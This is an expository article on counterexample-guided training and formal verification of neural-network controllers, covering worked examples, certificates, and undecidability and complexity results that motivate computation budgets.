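# Why Counterexample-Guided Training of Controllers May Never Finish, and What a Computation Budget Leaves Proved

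## How a controller is trained against a verifier

A controller is the part of a machine that, at regular intervals, reads the state of the system, such as a temperature or a tilt angle, and chooses an action in response. Thermostats have one, and so do drones that hold themselves level in the wind. Engineers can write the rule for choosing actions by hand, but for complicated machines they increasingly train a neural network by trial and error in simulation. This training often produces good behaviour on average, but it does not guarantee anything about the worst case.

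Counterexample-guided training tries to guarantee that a controller will not fail. A learner proposes a controller, a second program called the verifier looks for a situation in which it fails, and the learner trains again with that situation among its examples. The two programs alternate until the verifier can show that no failure remains. On some problems that never happens, and they continue until somebody stops them.

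### The parts, and a plant small enough to work by hand

A controller, or policy, is a function that maps the observed state to a control action. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters, written θ. The plant is the system being controlled, expressed as a rule that computes the next state from the current state and action. The plant and policy form a closed loop when they run together and each new state becomes the input to the next step.

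The specification is the requirement that the closed loop must meet, for example "never leave this region". Whether the loop meets it may depend on the system's initial state and on disturbances from its surroundings. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026), a method for training policies in simulation, therefore defines a scenario as an initial state together with the whole sequence of disturbances that follows. For a deterministic policy, the scenario determines everything that happens afterwards, so training can store a scenario that led to a failure and use it again.

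In a simple example, the plant's state is a single number x, and its next state is x' = 2x + u, where u is the control action. Without control, the state doubles at every step. The policy is u = −θx, where the gain θ is the only parameter. The specification requires any state that starts in [−1, 1] to stay there. There are no disturbances, so a scenario is just a starting state.

Putting the policy into the plant gives the closed loop x' = (2 − θ)x. Each step multiplies the state by 2 − θ, so the state stays in the interval from every start exactly when that factor is between −1 and 1. The safe gains are therefore from 1 to 3. Below 1 the correction is too weak, and above 3 it overshoots too far to the other side. Checking a single step from each state in the interval is enough, because if no state leaves in one step, none ever leaves.

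### From "for all" to a finite list

Written as a formula, the training problem is

∃θ ∀x : φ(θ, x)

which reads "there is a θ such that for all scenarios x the specification φ holds". In the example φ(θ, x) says that (2 − θ)x lies in [−1, 1].

The "for all" is the difficulty, because nobody can try infinitely many starting states one by one. Sometimes algebra can remove the quantifier, as it did above when it reduced a condition on every x in the interval to a condition on θ alone. *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2018), a set of lecture notes, discusses the limits of this method. With true-or-false variables, eliminating each one can make the formula exponentially larger, and beyond linear arithmetic there may be no effective procedure at all. The method is unlikely to work for a policy with thousands of parameters and a nonlinear plant.

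The counterexample loop, known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), instead keeps a finite list of scenarios and searches only for a θ that works on the list. This problem is easier, and it rules out no true solution, since a θ that works for all scenarios also works for those on the list. But a θ that works on the list may fail on other scenarios, so a separate check has to cover everything the list leaves out.

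### One round of the loop

Suppose the list holds one starting state, x = 0.5. The learner must find a gain θ for which (2 − θ) × 0.5 lies in [−1, 1], so any gain from 0 to 4 works. It proposes θ = 0.5, which is called the candidate.

The verifier now checks the candidate over the whole interval. With θ = 0.5, the closed loop is x' = 1.5x. The verifier returns x = 0.8, from which the next state is 1.2. A concrete scenario like this, in which the candidate breaks the specification, is a counterexample.

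The loop adds 0.8 to the list and returns the list to the learner. The new entry requires (2 − θ) × 0.8 to lie in [−1, 1], which leaves the gains from 0.75 to 3.25. The counterexample therefore eliminates every gain that fails on the same input, not just the one that produced it, which Solar-Lezama describes as the key to the method. If the learner next proposes θ = 2, the verifier finds no counterexample and the loop stops. If it proposes 0.8, which is still too weak, another round follows, and a learner that keeps choosing badly can keep the loop running forever.

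Learners for neural networks cannot solve for the permitted parameters this neatly. They usually measure how badly the controller violates the specification and reduce that number step by step. The learner in SMC-ES, for instance, makes small random changes to the parameters, simulates the changed policies on the worst scenarios in the current list, and moves the parameters toward the changes that performed better. The list guides such a search, but the search may not find parameters that meet the specification even on the listed scenarios.

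### Who looks for the counterexample

Two kinds of program can check the controller. One is a falsifier, which searches quickly for a failure by sampling at random or by moving in the direction that increases the violation. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) places falsification among the validation methods that give weaker guarantees than formal verification. Any failure a falsifier finds is real, but finding none does not prove the controller safe. In the example, a gain of 0.95 is unsafe, but the failure appears only from starting states beyond about ±0.952, which make up less than 5 per cent of the interval. Twenty random starting states would miss them all more than a third of the time.

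A verifier's answer of "no counterexample" establishes the guarantee, and if the verifier is exact, it does so for every scenario. One common tool is an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula, here one about real numbers, has a solution. The user gives it the negation of the specification ("is there an x in [−1, 1] whose next state lies outside that interval?"), and a "no" proves the candidate safe.

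A statistical verifier gives a weaker guarantee. It draws scenarios at random and establishes, with confidence at least 1 − δ, that a random scenario violates the specification with probability at most ε. A falsifier may sample in the same way, but a statistical verifier sets the number of draws in advance from ε and δ, so finding no violations is evidence of known strength. If starting states are uniformly distributed and ε is 5 per cent, such a test can correctly pass the gain of 0.95.

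Many exact verifiers sometimes give no verdict. One widely used tool, described by Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, computes a guaranteed lower bound, over a whole box of states at once, on the quantity that has to stay positive. If the bound is positive, the box is safe. If the bound is too loose to tell, the tool splits the box and tries again on the pieces. It can return "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", and "unknown" is not evidence that the policy is unsafe. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, make the same point about verifiers that compute an enlarged set of reachable states, because the enlarged set may touch the unsafe region when the true set does not.

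### Certificates

In the example, checking one step was enough to guarantee good behaviour for all time. For most plants it is not enough, because a car can be clear of the obstacle now but already moving too fast to stop. Engineers then look for a certificate, a function of the state with properties that a program can check locally and that together imply good behaviour at all later times. The classic example is the Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every trajectory of the closed loop. If one exists, the system settles at the resting point.

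V(x) = x² works for the example. One step changes it to (2 − θ)²x², which is smaller than x² for every gain strictly between 1 and 3. At exactly 1 or 3, the state keeps its size forever, which is safe but never settles. A barrier function plays the corresponding role for safety. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) uses one that is non-negative on all initial states and negative on all unsafe ones, with a condition on its rate of change that prevents the system from crossing between the two.

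The certificate may itself be a neural network. The candidate is then a policy paired with a certificate, and the learner adjusts the parameters of both. The formula has the same form as before, but its "there is" now covers both sets of parameters. A counterexample is a state where the certificate's conditions fail, which can happen even with a good policy if the certificate is badly chosen.

### Three ways a run can end

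Training succeeds when the verifier reports that no counterexample exists. The policy is then verified, with a guarantee that is exact or statistical, depending on the verifier.

A run can also end with a proof that no candidate works. Suppose the motor in the example is weak and allows only gains from 0 to 0.9. Once x = 1 is on the list, the learner needs a gain between 1 and 3, which the motor can't provide. Any controller that solves the full problem must also work on the listed examples, so no allowed gain solves the full problem either. *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, by Alur, Bodik and colleagues, includes this outcome in its description of the loop, which fails when the learner can find no candidate consistent with its examples. This failure is a proof only if the learner has searched exhaustively, so a failed attempt to train a neural network does not prove that no suitable network exists.

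Henzinger and colleagues describe the loop as continuing until the certificate passes or a preset criterion, such as a timeout, stops it. A computation budget is a limit of this kind, fixed in advance on time, rounds, memory or simulations. A run that reaches it without a verified policy or a proof of impossibility is inconclusive. SMC-ES returns the same "no solution found" whether its learner failed to find a policy for the current list or its budget ran out. Because the learner is a heuristic search, neither case shows that no safe policy exists.

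### From program synthesis to neural controllers

The loop comes from program synthesis. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) presented a language in which a programmer leaves holes in a program and a synthesizer fills them so that the program matches a separate specification on every input. Two solvers for true-or-false formulas exchanged candidates and counterexamples. The system completed an implementation of the AES cipher in about an hour. The name CEGIS followed in 2008, when *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures* (Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík) generalised the algorithm to programs whose parts run at the same time.

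The scheme also works when the candidate is not a program, and control engineers adopted it, at first largely with polynomials as certificates. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020), the learner trains a control function together with a neural Lyapunov function. The paper's checker is called a falsifier, but it is an SMT solver whose "no counterexample" result is a proof, so it is a verifier in the sense used above. The proof excludes a tiny ball around the resting point, where rounding errors would make the calculation unreliable. The solver also works with a small numerical tolerance η, so some of its counterexamples may be spurious. These don't weaken the guarantee, because the learner treats them as extra training points.

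Abate (2025) remarks in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* that pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier is unintuitive but works surprisingly often. Current systems vary both the learner and the verifier. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) combines three fast heuristic searches for counterexamples with an SMT solver, which also finds counterexamples and performs the formal verification. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes the certificates, and an SMT solver or the proof checker Lean verifies them. Other systems end the counterexample stage without a proof. For example, the first training stage of *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) ends when fewer than 1 per cent of its test points violate the condition and the set of counterexamples has not grown for 100 iterations.

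Li and colleagues argue that counterexample-guided training tends to need specially designed starting parameters and may produce networks that are hard to verify. They favour certified training, in which the learner directly improves the verifier's guaranteed bounds and uses counterexamples as a supplement. On a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, a model trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained by the counterexample loop.

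### Questions that no algorithm settles

Better learners and faster verifiers shorten many runs, but some limits do not depend on engineering. Stating these limits requires three terms from the theory of computation, which apply to classes of yes/no questions. A class is decidable if some algorithm halts with the right answer on every question in it. "Is this gain safe for the example plant?" is decidable for gains given as fractions, because an algorithm can compare the gain with 1 and with 3.

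A class of yes-or-no questions is semi-decidable if some algorithm halts on every question whose answer is yes but may run forever when the answer is no. It is undecidable if no algorithm halts with the right answer on every question. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. It is semi-decidable because one can run the program and answer yes if it stops. But while the program is still running, an observer cannot tell whether it is slow or will never stop.

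Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Suppose a program H could do this. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program, runs H to determine whether that program halts when given its own text, and then runs for ever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it runs for ever if H outputs that it halts, and halts if H outputs that it runs for ever. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

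A falsifier that works through every fraction in [−1, 1] is in the same position as the observer. It will eventually reach a failing state if the gain is unsafe, but it will search forever if the gain is safe. In the example, algebra makes this endless search unnecessary. For general nonlinear plants with continuous uncertainty, Curcio and colleagues state that even whether a safe policy exists is undecidable, and they give this as their reason for putting a budget on the loop.

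## Which questions about a learned controller no algorithm can decide

Asking whether any safe policy exists means considering every possible policy. An engineer with a finished controller can ask a narrower question, which is whether the deterministic closed loop will ever enter a bad state from a given starting state. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that even this question is undecidable when the controller is a neural network and the loop runs for unlimited time.

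Their networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant to get a sum y, and outputs ReLU(y) = max(y, 0), which is y if y is positive and zero otherwise. The proof shows that a loop built from these units can carry out any computer program. An algorithm that could always tell whether the loop reaches a bad state could therefore tell whether any given program halts, which Turing's argument rules out.

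### A computer with two counters

Ordinary programming languages are awkward to translate into neurons, so the proof uses a much simpler kind of computer. A two-counter machine has two counters, A and B, each holding a whole number that is never negative. Its program is a list of numbered lines, and each line contains one of these instructions:

- add 1 to a counter;
- subtract 1 from a counter, or leave it alone if it is already 0;
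- if a counter is 0, go to a given line, and otherwise go to the next line;
- stop (on the last line only).

The machine starts at line 0 with both counters at 0. Three numbers describe its situation completely: the current line, the value of A and the value of B.

A counter can hold a number large enough to encode the whole memory of an ordinary computer, so this small machine can imitate any program, though very slowly. Its halting problem is therefore undecidable too. Schilling and Zimmermann take this fact from Marvin Minsky's 1967 textbook.

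Here is a program with three lines:

- 0: add 1 to A
- 1: if B is 0, go to line 0
- 2: stop

### One machine step as a neural network

The network takes the current line p and the counters A and B as inputs and outputs their values after one instruction.

Each instruction needs a switch that is on only when the program has reached its line. For whole numbers p, the expression

s₁ = ReLU(1 − ReLU(p − 1) − ReLU(1 − p))

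equals 1 when p is 1 and 0 when p is anything else. The switch for line 0 is shorter, s₀ = ReLU(1 − p), because line numbers are never negative.

The new value of A is A + s₀, which adds 1 on line 0 and leaves A unchanged on the other lines. To subtract, a program would use ReLU(A − s), which cannot fall below zero.

The jump also depends on the counter B. The expression ReLU(s₁ − B) equals 1 only if the program is on line 1 and B is 0, since any larger B makes the difference zero or negative. Normally the program moves one line forward. The jump takes it from line 1 to line 0 instead of line 2, which is a difference of two lines, so the new line number is

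p' = p + s₀ + s₁ − 2 × ReLU(s₁ − B)

B never changes in this program, so the network copies it. On line 2 both switches are off and the network outputs its input unchanged, which means the machine has stopped.

Schilling and Zimmermann do the same for every program. They build one group of neurons for each instruction except the stop instruction, and run all the groups at once. Only the group for the current line computes new values, and the others copy their inputs. A program with k lines has k − 1 groups, so the sum of their outputs includes k − 2 extra copies of the input, which the last layer subtracts.

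The plant x' = u closes the loop by making the controller's output the next state, so each control step carries out one machine step. The starting state is (0, 0, 0), and a state is bad if its line number is that of the stop instruction. The closed loop therefore reaches a bad state exactly when the program halts.

No algorithm can decide safety for every such loop. If one could, we could use it to decide whether any given two-counter program halts, by building the program's network with the recipe and running the algorithm on the resulting loop. But no algorithm can decide halting for all two-counter programs.

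### What simulation misses and an invariant proves

These are the first states of the example:

| Step | Line | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

After a million steps the machine is at line 0 with A at 500,000, and it has not stopped. A longer simulation would add more rows of the same kind. A repeated state would prove that the machine would never stop, but no state repeats because A keeps growing. Another program might look just as repetitive for a million steps and stop at the next one.

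A reader can see that the program never stops, because nothing changes B. B stays 0, so the jump on line 1 always happens and the program never reaches line 2. This argument uses an invariant, which is a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Here the invariant is "B is 0 and the line is 0 or 1". The starting state has this property, a step from any state that has it leads to another that has it, and no bad state has it. None of these three checks involves more than one step, but together they prove that the program is safe for all time.

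In the earlier example, x' = (2 − θ)x, the interval [−1, 1] is an invariant for every safe gain. A barrier function is another way to express an invariant.

The theorem implies that no program can find a suitable invariant whenever the loop is safe. Suppose one could, and we ran it alongside a simulation of the loop. The simulation would eventually reach a bad state if the loop were unsafe, and the program would eventually produce an invariant if it were safe. One of the two would always finish, so together they would decide safety, which is impossible.

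The same reasoning shows that some safe loops have no usable invariant. If a computer can carry out the three checks on any formula in a language, such as combinations of linear inequalities, then a program could check every formula in that language, shortest first. If every safe loop had an invariant in the language, this search would always find it, which the previous paragraph rules out. The set of states a safe loop actually visits is always an invariant, but the language may have no formula that separates those states from the bad ones. A richer language would cover more loops, but it would still miss some as long as a computer can do the checks.

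### How simple the controller can be

The theorem holds even for a very simple system. The plant only passes on the control action, there is one starting state, and a state is defined as bad if one output equals a given number. The network has whole-number weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. Longer programs require wider layers, but not more layers.

One hidden layer is also enough. Schilling and Zimmermann combine the six hidden layers into a single wide layer, where each passes its result to the next at the following control step. One step of the old loop therefore takes seven steps in the new one. A single 1 moves around a ring of seven extra numbers to mark the steps that count, so that half-finished results cannot trigger a false alarm. However, the numbers of inputs and outputs now grow with the program.

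### Finding failures from a whole region

From a single starting state, a long enough simulation will find any failure, so reaching a bad state is semi-decidable. But specifications usually cover a region of infinitely many starting states, and nobody can simulate them all one at a time.

For some plants, Büchi automata offer a way around this. A Büchi automaton is a machine with finitely many internal states that reads an infinite string, such as the binary digits of a real number, and accepts the string if the machine passes through certain marked states infinitely often. These automata can check additions and comparisons digit by digit, and earlier researchers had shown how to turn any ReLU network into an automaton that accepts exactly the network's correct input-output pairs.

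If an automaton can describe the plant as well, Schilling and Zimmermann chain the two automata together k times. The resulting automaton accepts a pair of states if the loop gets from the first to the second in k steps. They then restrict the first state to the starting region and the second to the bad region. Whether the automaton still accepts any pair is decidable. Repeating this test for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on will find a failure if any starting state in the region leads to one, but will never end if the loop is safe.

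This procedure works for plants that switch between finitely many linear rules, a class that can describe adaptive cruise control. It also works for the trivial plant x' = u. Safety is undecidable even for that plant, so no procedure can go beyond semi-decidability and decide safety for the whole class.

### What changes when time is limited

If the specification covers only the first T steps, one can join T copies of the network and the plant end to end and check a single pass through the result. For ReLU networks and linear plants, this check is decidable because it can be written as a formula of linear arithmetic, and *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives an algorithm for such formulas. The remaining question is how much computation the check takes.

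Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, answer this for ReLU networks with at most four neurons in any hidden layer. Each output of the network becomes its next input, as in the trivial plant, and the question is whether any starting state in a given region leads to a bad region.

| Time limit T | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| written as T tally marks | NP-complete |
| written in binary | NEXP-complete |
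| none | undecidable |

How T is written matters because complexity theory measures running time against the length of the problem's description. A limit of one million takes a million tally marks but only 20 binary digits. When T is written in binary, a short description can therefore require a simulation exponentially longer than the description.

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the description's length. Here the evidence is a starting state, and the check is to simulate T steps. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for them. This is the P versus NP question. NEXP is the corresponding class that allows exponentially more time for the check, and NEXP-complete problems are known to have no polynomial-time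 algorithm.

A narrow network is therefore not necessarily easy to verify. Verification takes polynomial time with one neuron per layer, and the case of two neurons is open. With three or more, according to Bournez and colleagues, the difficulty depends mainly on the network's depth and the number of steps.

This construction can use one network for all programs, whereas Schilling and Zimmermann needed a new one for each. A universal program reads another program as data and runs it. Building the network from a universal program gives a fixed controller for which no algorithm can decide for every starting state whether the loop will reach the bad region.

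### Why a box of starting states was an obstacle

The state in the two-counter construction can grow without limit, which no physical plant allows. Bournez and colleagues keep all four coordinates between 0 and 1. They simulate a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols one cell at a time on an endless tape, and store the tape in the digits of a number.

Ordinary binary digits don't work for this because 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number, so two different tapes would share one code. A ReLU network also can't compute the first digit exactly, because that digit jumps from 0 to 1 at ½ and the network's output is continuous. The solution, which goes back to work on recurrent networks in 1991, is to write numbers in base 4, using only the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1.

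The tape 0, 1, 1 then becomes 0.133 in base 4, which is 31/64. A code lies between ¼ and ½ if its first digit is 1, and between ¾ and 1 if its first digit is 3. A ReLU network can read the first digit with a function that is 1 on the lower interval, 3 on the upper one and rises continuously through the gap. To move along the tape, the network multiplies the code by 4 and subtracts that digit. Here this gives 4 × 31/64 − 1 = 15/16, which is 0.33 in base 4.

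Engineers, however, ask whether whole boxes of states are safe, such as "every state with this coordinate between 0 and 1". Almost no point in a box is a valid code, because a single digit 0 or 2 anywhere rules a point out. Nobody designed the network's behavior at these invalid points. Starting from one of them, the state might enter the bad region even though the program never halts, and then we could not infer anything about the program from the answer to the safety question.

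A ReLU network put in front as a filter cannot turn every input into a valid code unless it turns them all into the same code. The network computes a continuous function, so its outputs over a box form a connected set. The valid codes have gaps between them everywhere, so the only connected sets of codes are single points.

Bournez and colleagues allow invalid inputs but mark them with the fourth coordinate, which starts at 0. Before each simulated step, the network checks the leading digits and raises the fourth coordinate if any of them is not 1 or 3. The coordinate can never decrease, and the bad region includes only states in which it is 0. For example, the starting value 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4. Its first digit is 0, so the check gives an error of 1/2 and the fourth coordinate rises to 1/2 at the first step. After that, the loop can never enter the bad region.

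The simulation brings the digits to the front one at a time, and the network checks each one then, so it does not need to inspect infinitely many digits at the start. Digits that the program never reads go unchecked, which is harmless because replacing them with valid ones would not change the run.

The box matters most for the two problems with a time limit, where much of the difficulty is in finding the right starting state. For unlimited time, the proof needs only one starting state, as it did with the two-counter machine. The box is flat in two directions because the fourth coordinate and a third coordinate, used for intermediate results, both start at 0.

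### How far this applies to real controllers

All these constructions depend on exact arithmetic. Each move along the tape multiplies the stored number by 4, along with any error in it. An error of one billionth grows to more than 1 after 15 moves, so a little sensor noise would destroy the simulation. A loop that runs entirely on a digital computer also has only finitely many states. If its state consists of three 32-bit numbers, for example, it has about 8 × 10²⁸ possible states. Without outside input, the loop must eventually repeat a state, so its safety is decidable in principle, although in the worst case the repetition would take too long for anyone to observe.

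The networks are also built by hand, and Bournez and colleagues list trained networks as an open problem. They expect networks that never enlarge the difference between two states to fall below the upper two levels of difficulty, at least when time is limited. The theorems rule out a single method that works on all controllers, so every verifier that is never wrong will fail to answer on some of them. This doesn't imply that a typical trained controller is hard to verify.

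Bournez and colleagues show that even estimating the worst output a network will produce over unlimited time, to within any fixed error below ¼, is undecidable.

### Undecidability without a neural network

Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* that the question is undecidable even for physical systems controlled by explicit, hand-written rules, because these systems can also simulate two-counter machines. The question remains undecidable if the network is replaced with a decision tree, which people often find easier to understand. Schilling and colleagues had earlier encoded two-counter machines in systems controlled by decision trees.

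Some plants can simulate a universal Turing machine without a controller. Schilling and Zimmermann cite a 1999 result by Pascal Koiran and Cristopher Moore, who found smooth functions of one or two variables that do this when applied repeatedly. So if the plant is complicated enough, the safety question is undecidable even when the controller does nothing.

Limited information can also make a control problem undecidable, even with finitely many states. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) has finitely many states and actions, but the actions have random effects and the policy sees only an observation that several states may share. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* that it is undecidable whether some policy avoids the bad states forever with a probability above a given threshold. Because one observation may not be enough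 to identify the state, a policy may have to consider its whole history, which can be arbitrarily long.

Their example is a robot on a grid of twelve cells that sees only the colour of its current cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays put. A policy that moves right three times and then alternates between two safe cells reaches those cells with probability 0.9³, or 0.729. The policy needs only four memory states.

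Chakraborty and colleagues prove that whenever some policy exceeds the threshold, one with finite memory does too. An algorithm can therefore check all finite-memory policies one by one, each in polynomial time. With a threshold of 0.7, the search would end at the robot's four-state policy at the latest, but it would never end if no policy could exceed the threshold. The search for a safe policy in a POMDP is thus guaranteed to succeed if one exists, as the search for a failure was for a fixed ReLU controller. If the specification covers only a fixed number of steps, the POMDP question becomes decidable.

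Memory inside the network can also make a question undecidable. A recurrent neural network keeps some internal numbers from one step to the next while it reads a sequence of inputs. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether some input sequence makes its output reach a given threshold.

### Formulas that a computer can and cannot decide

All the undecidable questions so far involve an unlimited number of steps. Checking an invariant or a certificate involves only one step, and whether an algorithm can decide it depends on which functions appear in the formula.

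In the example plant, the condition −1 ≤ (2 − θ)x ≤ 1 is linear in x once θ is known. The same holds for a ReLU network with fixed weights, because the unknown inputs are only multiplied by constants. When the parameters are also unknown, the formula contains products of unknowns, such as θx. Wurm (2026) shows in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that deciding whether some choice of parameters and input drives a network to a given result is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This is true even for networks whose units just output weighted sums, which are easy to verify when the weights are fixed.

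An algorithm can still decide whether safe parameters exist if the plant is polynomial, the network has a fixed size and the specification covers a fixed number of steps. This follows from Alfred Tarski's algorithm, which decides every formula about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparisons, "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is". It can also handle ReLU, which is a choice between two linear cases. But Bollig gives the running time of the known algorithms as doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

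Many networks use smooth functions such as tanh or the sigmoid in place of ReLU, and both contain the exponential function. Nobody knows whether formulas with the exponential function are decidable, a question Tarski raised. Bollig shows that this question is equivalent to whether verification is decidable for networks with a set of activation functions that includes tanh and the sigmoid.

No algorithm can decide the truth of every formula about real numbers that uses the sine function, which appears in the equations of pendulums and robot arms. The sine of a number is zero exactly at the whole-number multiples of π. A formula can therefore define π as the number p between 3 and 4 with sin(p) = 0, and then require x to be a whole number by stating that sin(px) = 0. Such formulas can express whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed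 the proof that no algorithm can answer that question for every polynomial equation.

The argument works only if x can be arbitrarily large. A pendulum's angle and speed normally stay within known limits, and for variables with such limits, solvers that tolerate a small numerical error η can always reach an answer.

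## What undecidability implies for a loop and its budget

Curcio and colleagues stop their counterexample loop when a computation budget runs out, and they justify this with undecidability. Their argument, from July 2026, has three steps:

1. For general nonlinear plants with continuous uncertainty, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a safe policy exists.
2. The verifier may therefore keep finding counterexamples for infinitely many rounds.
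3. The loop therefore needs a budget that forces it to stop.

Step 1 is stated without a proof or a reference. Step 2 does not follow from step 1 alone. A budget can be necessary even when the problem is decidable.

### What follows for every procedure

A procedure is sound if every answer it gives is correct. For an undecidable class of problems, every sound procedure leaves infinitely many instances unanswered, where an instance is one particular plant and specification. If it left only finitely many unanswered, adding a table of their correct answers would produce a procedure that decides the class. This argument holds even if nobody knows those answers, because decidability only requires that a correct program exists.

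No single instance is undecidable, because its answer is either "yes" or "no", and a program that always prints the right one is correct for that instance. The problem is undecidable for the class of all plants with computable rules. The example plant x' = 2x + u belongs to that class, but a little algebra shows which of its gains are safe.

Besides finding counterexamples forever, a loop can also fail to answer because a single call to the verifier never returns, or because the loop stops and reports "unknown". In SMC-ES, the verifier is a statistical test that always ends, and the learner has its own budget. Neither a passed test nor a failed search settles whether a safe policy exists, so SMC-ES could stop on every instance without contradicting undecidability. In the experiments Curcio and colleagues report, it ended with a verified policy on every task.

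### When undecidability does imply endless counterexamples

Step 2 is valid if every call to the learner and the verifier ends and the loop stops only with a correct answer. A search for an invariant can meet both conditions.

In one example, a ReLU controller drives the plant x' = u from one starting state. The learner proposes a set of states described by linear inequalities. The verifier runs the three checks for an invariant, which always end because they use only linear arithmetic. If a step leads out of the set, the verifier returns the states before and after that step, and the learner adds the pair to its list.

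If the listed steps form a path from the starting state to a bad state, the closed loop is unsafe and the search stops. Otherwise the learner can find a set that fits the list, such as the starting state and every state the listed steps reach from it. Each call to the learner therefore ends too.

If this search stopped on every instance, it would decide safety, which Schilling and Zimmermann proved impossible. So the search never stops on some instance. Since every call ends, the verifier must return infinitely many counterexamples on that instance.

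The converse is false, since a learner that keeps choosing badly can run forever even on a decidable problem.

### Why no formula gives a long enough budget

For an undecidable class, no computable formula can take the plant and specification and give a budget long enough to find a policy whenever one exists.

The proof assumes that success is recognisable. This means that some search eventually finds and confirms a solution whenever one exists, and never reports one otherwise. Suppose a formula B gave enough steps for this search on every solvable instance. The following program would then decide the class:

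1. Compute B for the instance.
2. Run the search for B steps.
3. Answer "solvable" if the search has succeeded, and "unsolvable" if it has not.

Since the class is undecidable, B cannot exist. For every computable formula, however large the budget it gives, infinitely many solvable instances need more steps.

The POMDP problem of Chakraborty and colleagues satisfies the assumption, because the search always finds a policy if one exists. So no formula can compute, for every such problem, how many memory states are enough.

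For ReLU controllers running for unlimited time, a procedure can eventually detect every loop that fails, but no procedure can confirm every loop that is safe. The proof above therefore applies to the search for failures, and no formula gives how long to simulate a loop before concluding that it is safe.

### Busy beavers

A long enough budget exists for each size of problem, even though no formula gives it. In 1962 Tibor Radó defined S(n) as the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n internal states and two symbols can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. There are finitely many such machines, so S(n) is a definite number.

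*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains that a way to compute the busy beaver function, S(n), would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape. One could run an n-state machine for more than S(n) steps, and if it had not halted by then, it never would. Radó proved that S eventually exceeds every computable function.

| States | Longest run that halts |
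|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | unknown |

BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives a lower bound for six states, which can be described using three towers of 10s, where each 10 is the exponent of the one below. The first tower has eight 10s. The number of 10s in the second equals the value of the first, and the number in the third equals the value of the second. S(6) is larger than the value of the third tower.

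*Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) points out that a busy beaver function can be defined for any model of computation that can run every program. For the networks built from two-counter machines, this function gives the longest time that an unsafe loop with a program of a given length can run before it reaches a bad state. A simulation budget must be at least that long to catch every failure.

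### Raising the budget and sharing time

If a program can recognise success, it can find it without knowing the necessary budget. It can try a budget of one step, then two, then four, and keep doubling until it succeeds. If the search needs t steps, the first sufficient budget is less than 2t, and all the attempts together take fewer than 4t steps, even if each starts from the beginning.

Doubling does not help if the search is stuck on a candidate whose check never ends. The program can instead divide its time among the candidates, a method called dovetailing. In round k, it starts checking candidate k and runs one step of the check for each candidate from 1 to k.

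Suppose the check of candidate 1 never ends and candidate 3 passes its check at the fourth step. Candidate 3 gets its first step in round 3 and its fourth in round 6. By then the program has used at most 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 steps. A program that finished each check before starting the next would never reach candidate 3.

Dovetailing eventually finds every recognisable success on its list, but it never confirms that the list contains none, because the next round might succeed even after a million rounds without success.

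The list must also contain a solution. A list of all fractions contains safe gains for the example plant, because every gain from 1 to 3 is safe. If the only safe gain were √2, the list would miss it. For a network with 1,000 parameters, trying only two values of each would require about 10³⁰¹ candidates. Practical learners therefore do not work through a complete list, and more time does not guarantee that they will find a solution.

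### Computers use rounded numbers

A controller on a digital computer uses numbers of limited precision, so undecidability may be irrelevant to it. *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (Bazille, Bournez and colleagues, 2016) determines how hard it is, after rounding, to decide whether any state in a starting region ever leads to a bad region. The paper covers systems whose states have coordinates between 0 and 1 and whose rules consist of linear pieces that join without jumps.

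| Numbers | Time | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| exact | unlimited | undecidable |
| exact | limit written as tally marks | NP-complete |
| rounded | unlimited | PSPACE-complete |

These results hold with as few as two coordinates. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for its hardest problems, called PSPACE-complete problems.

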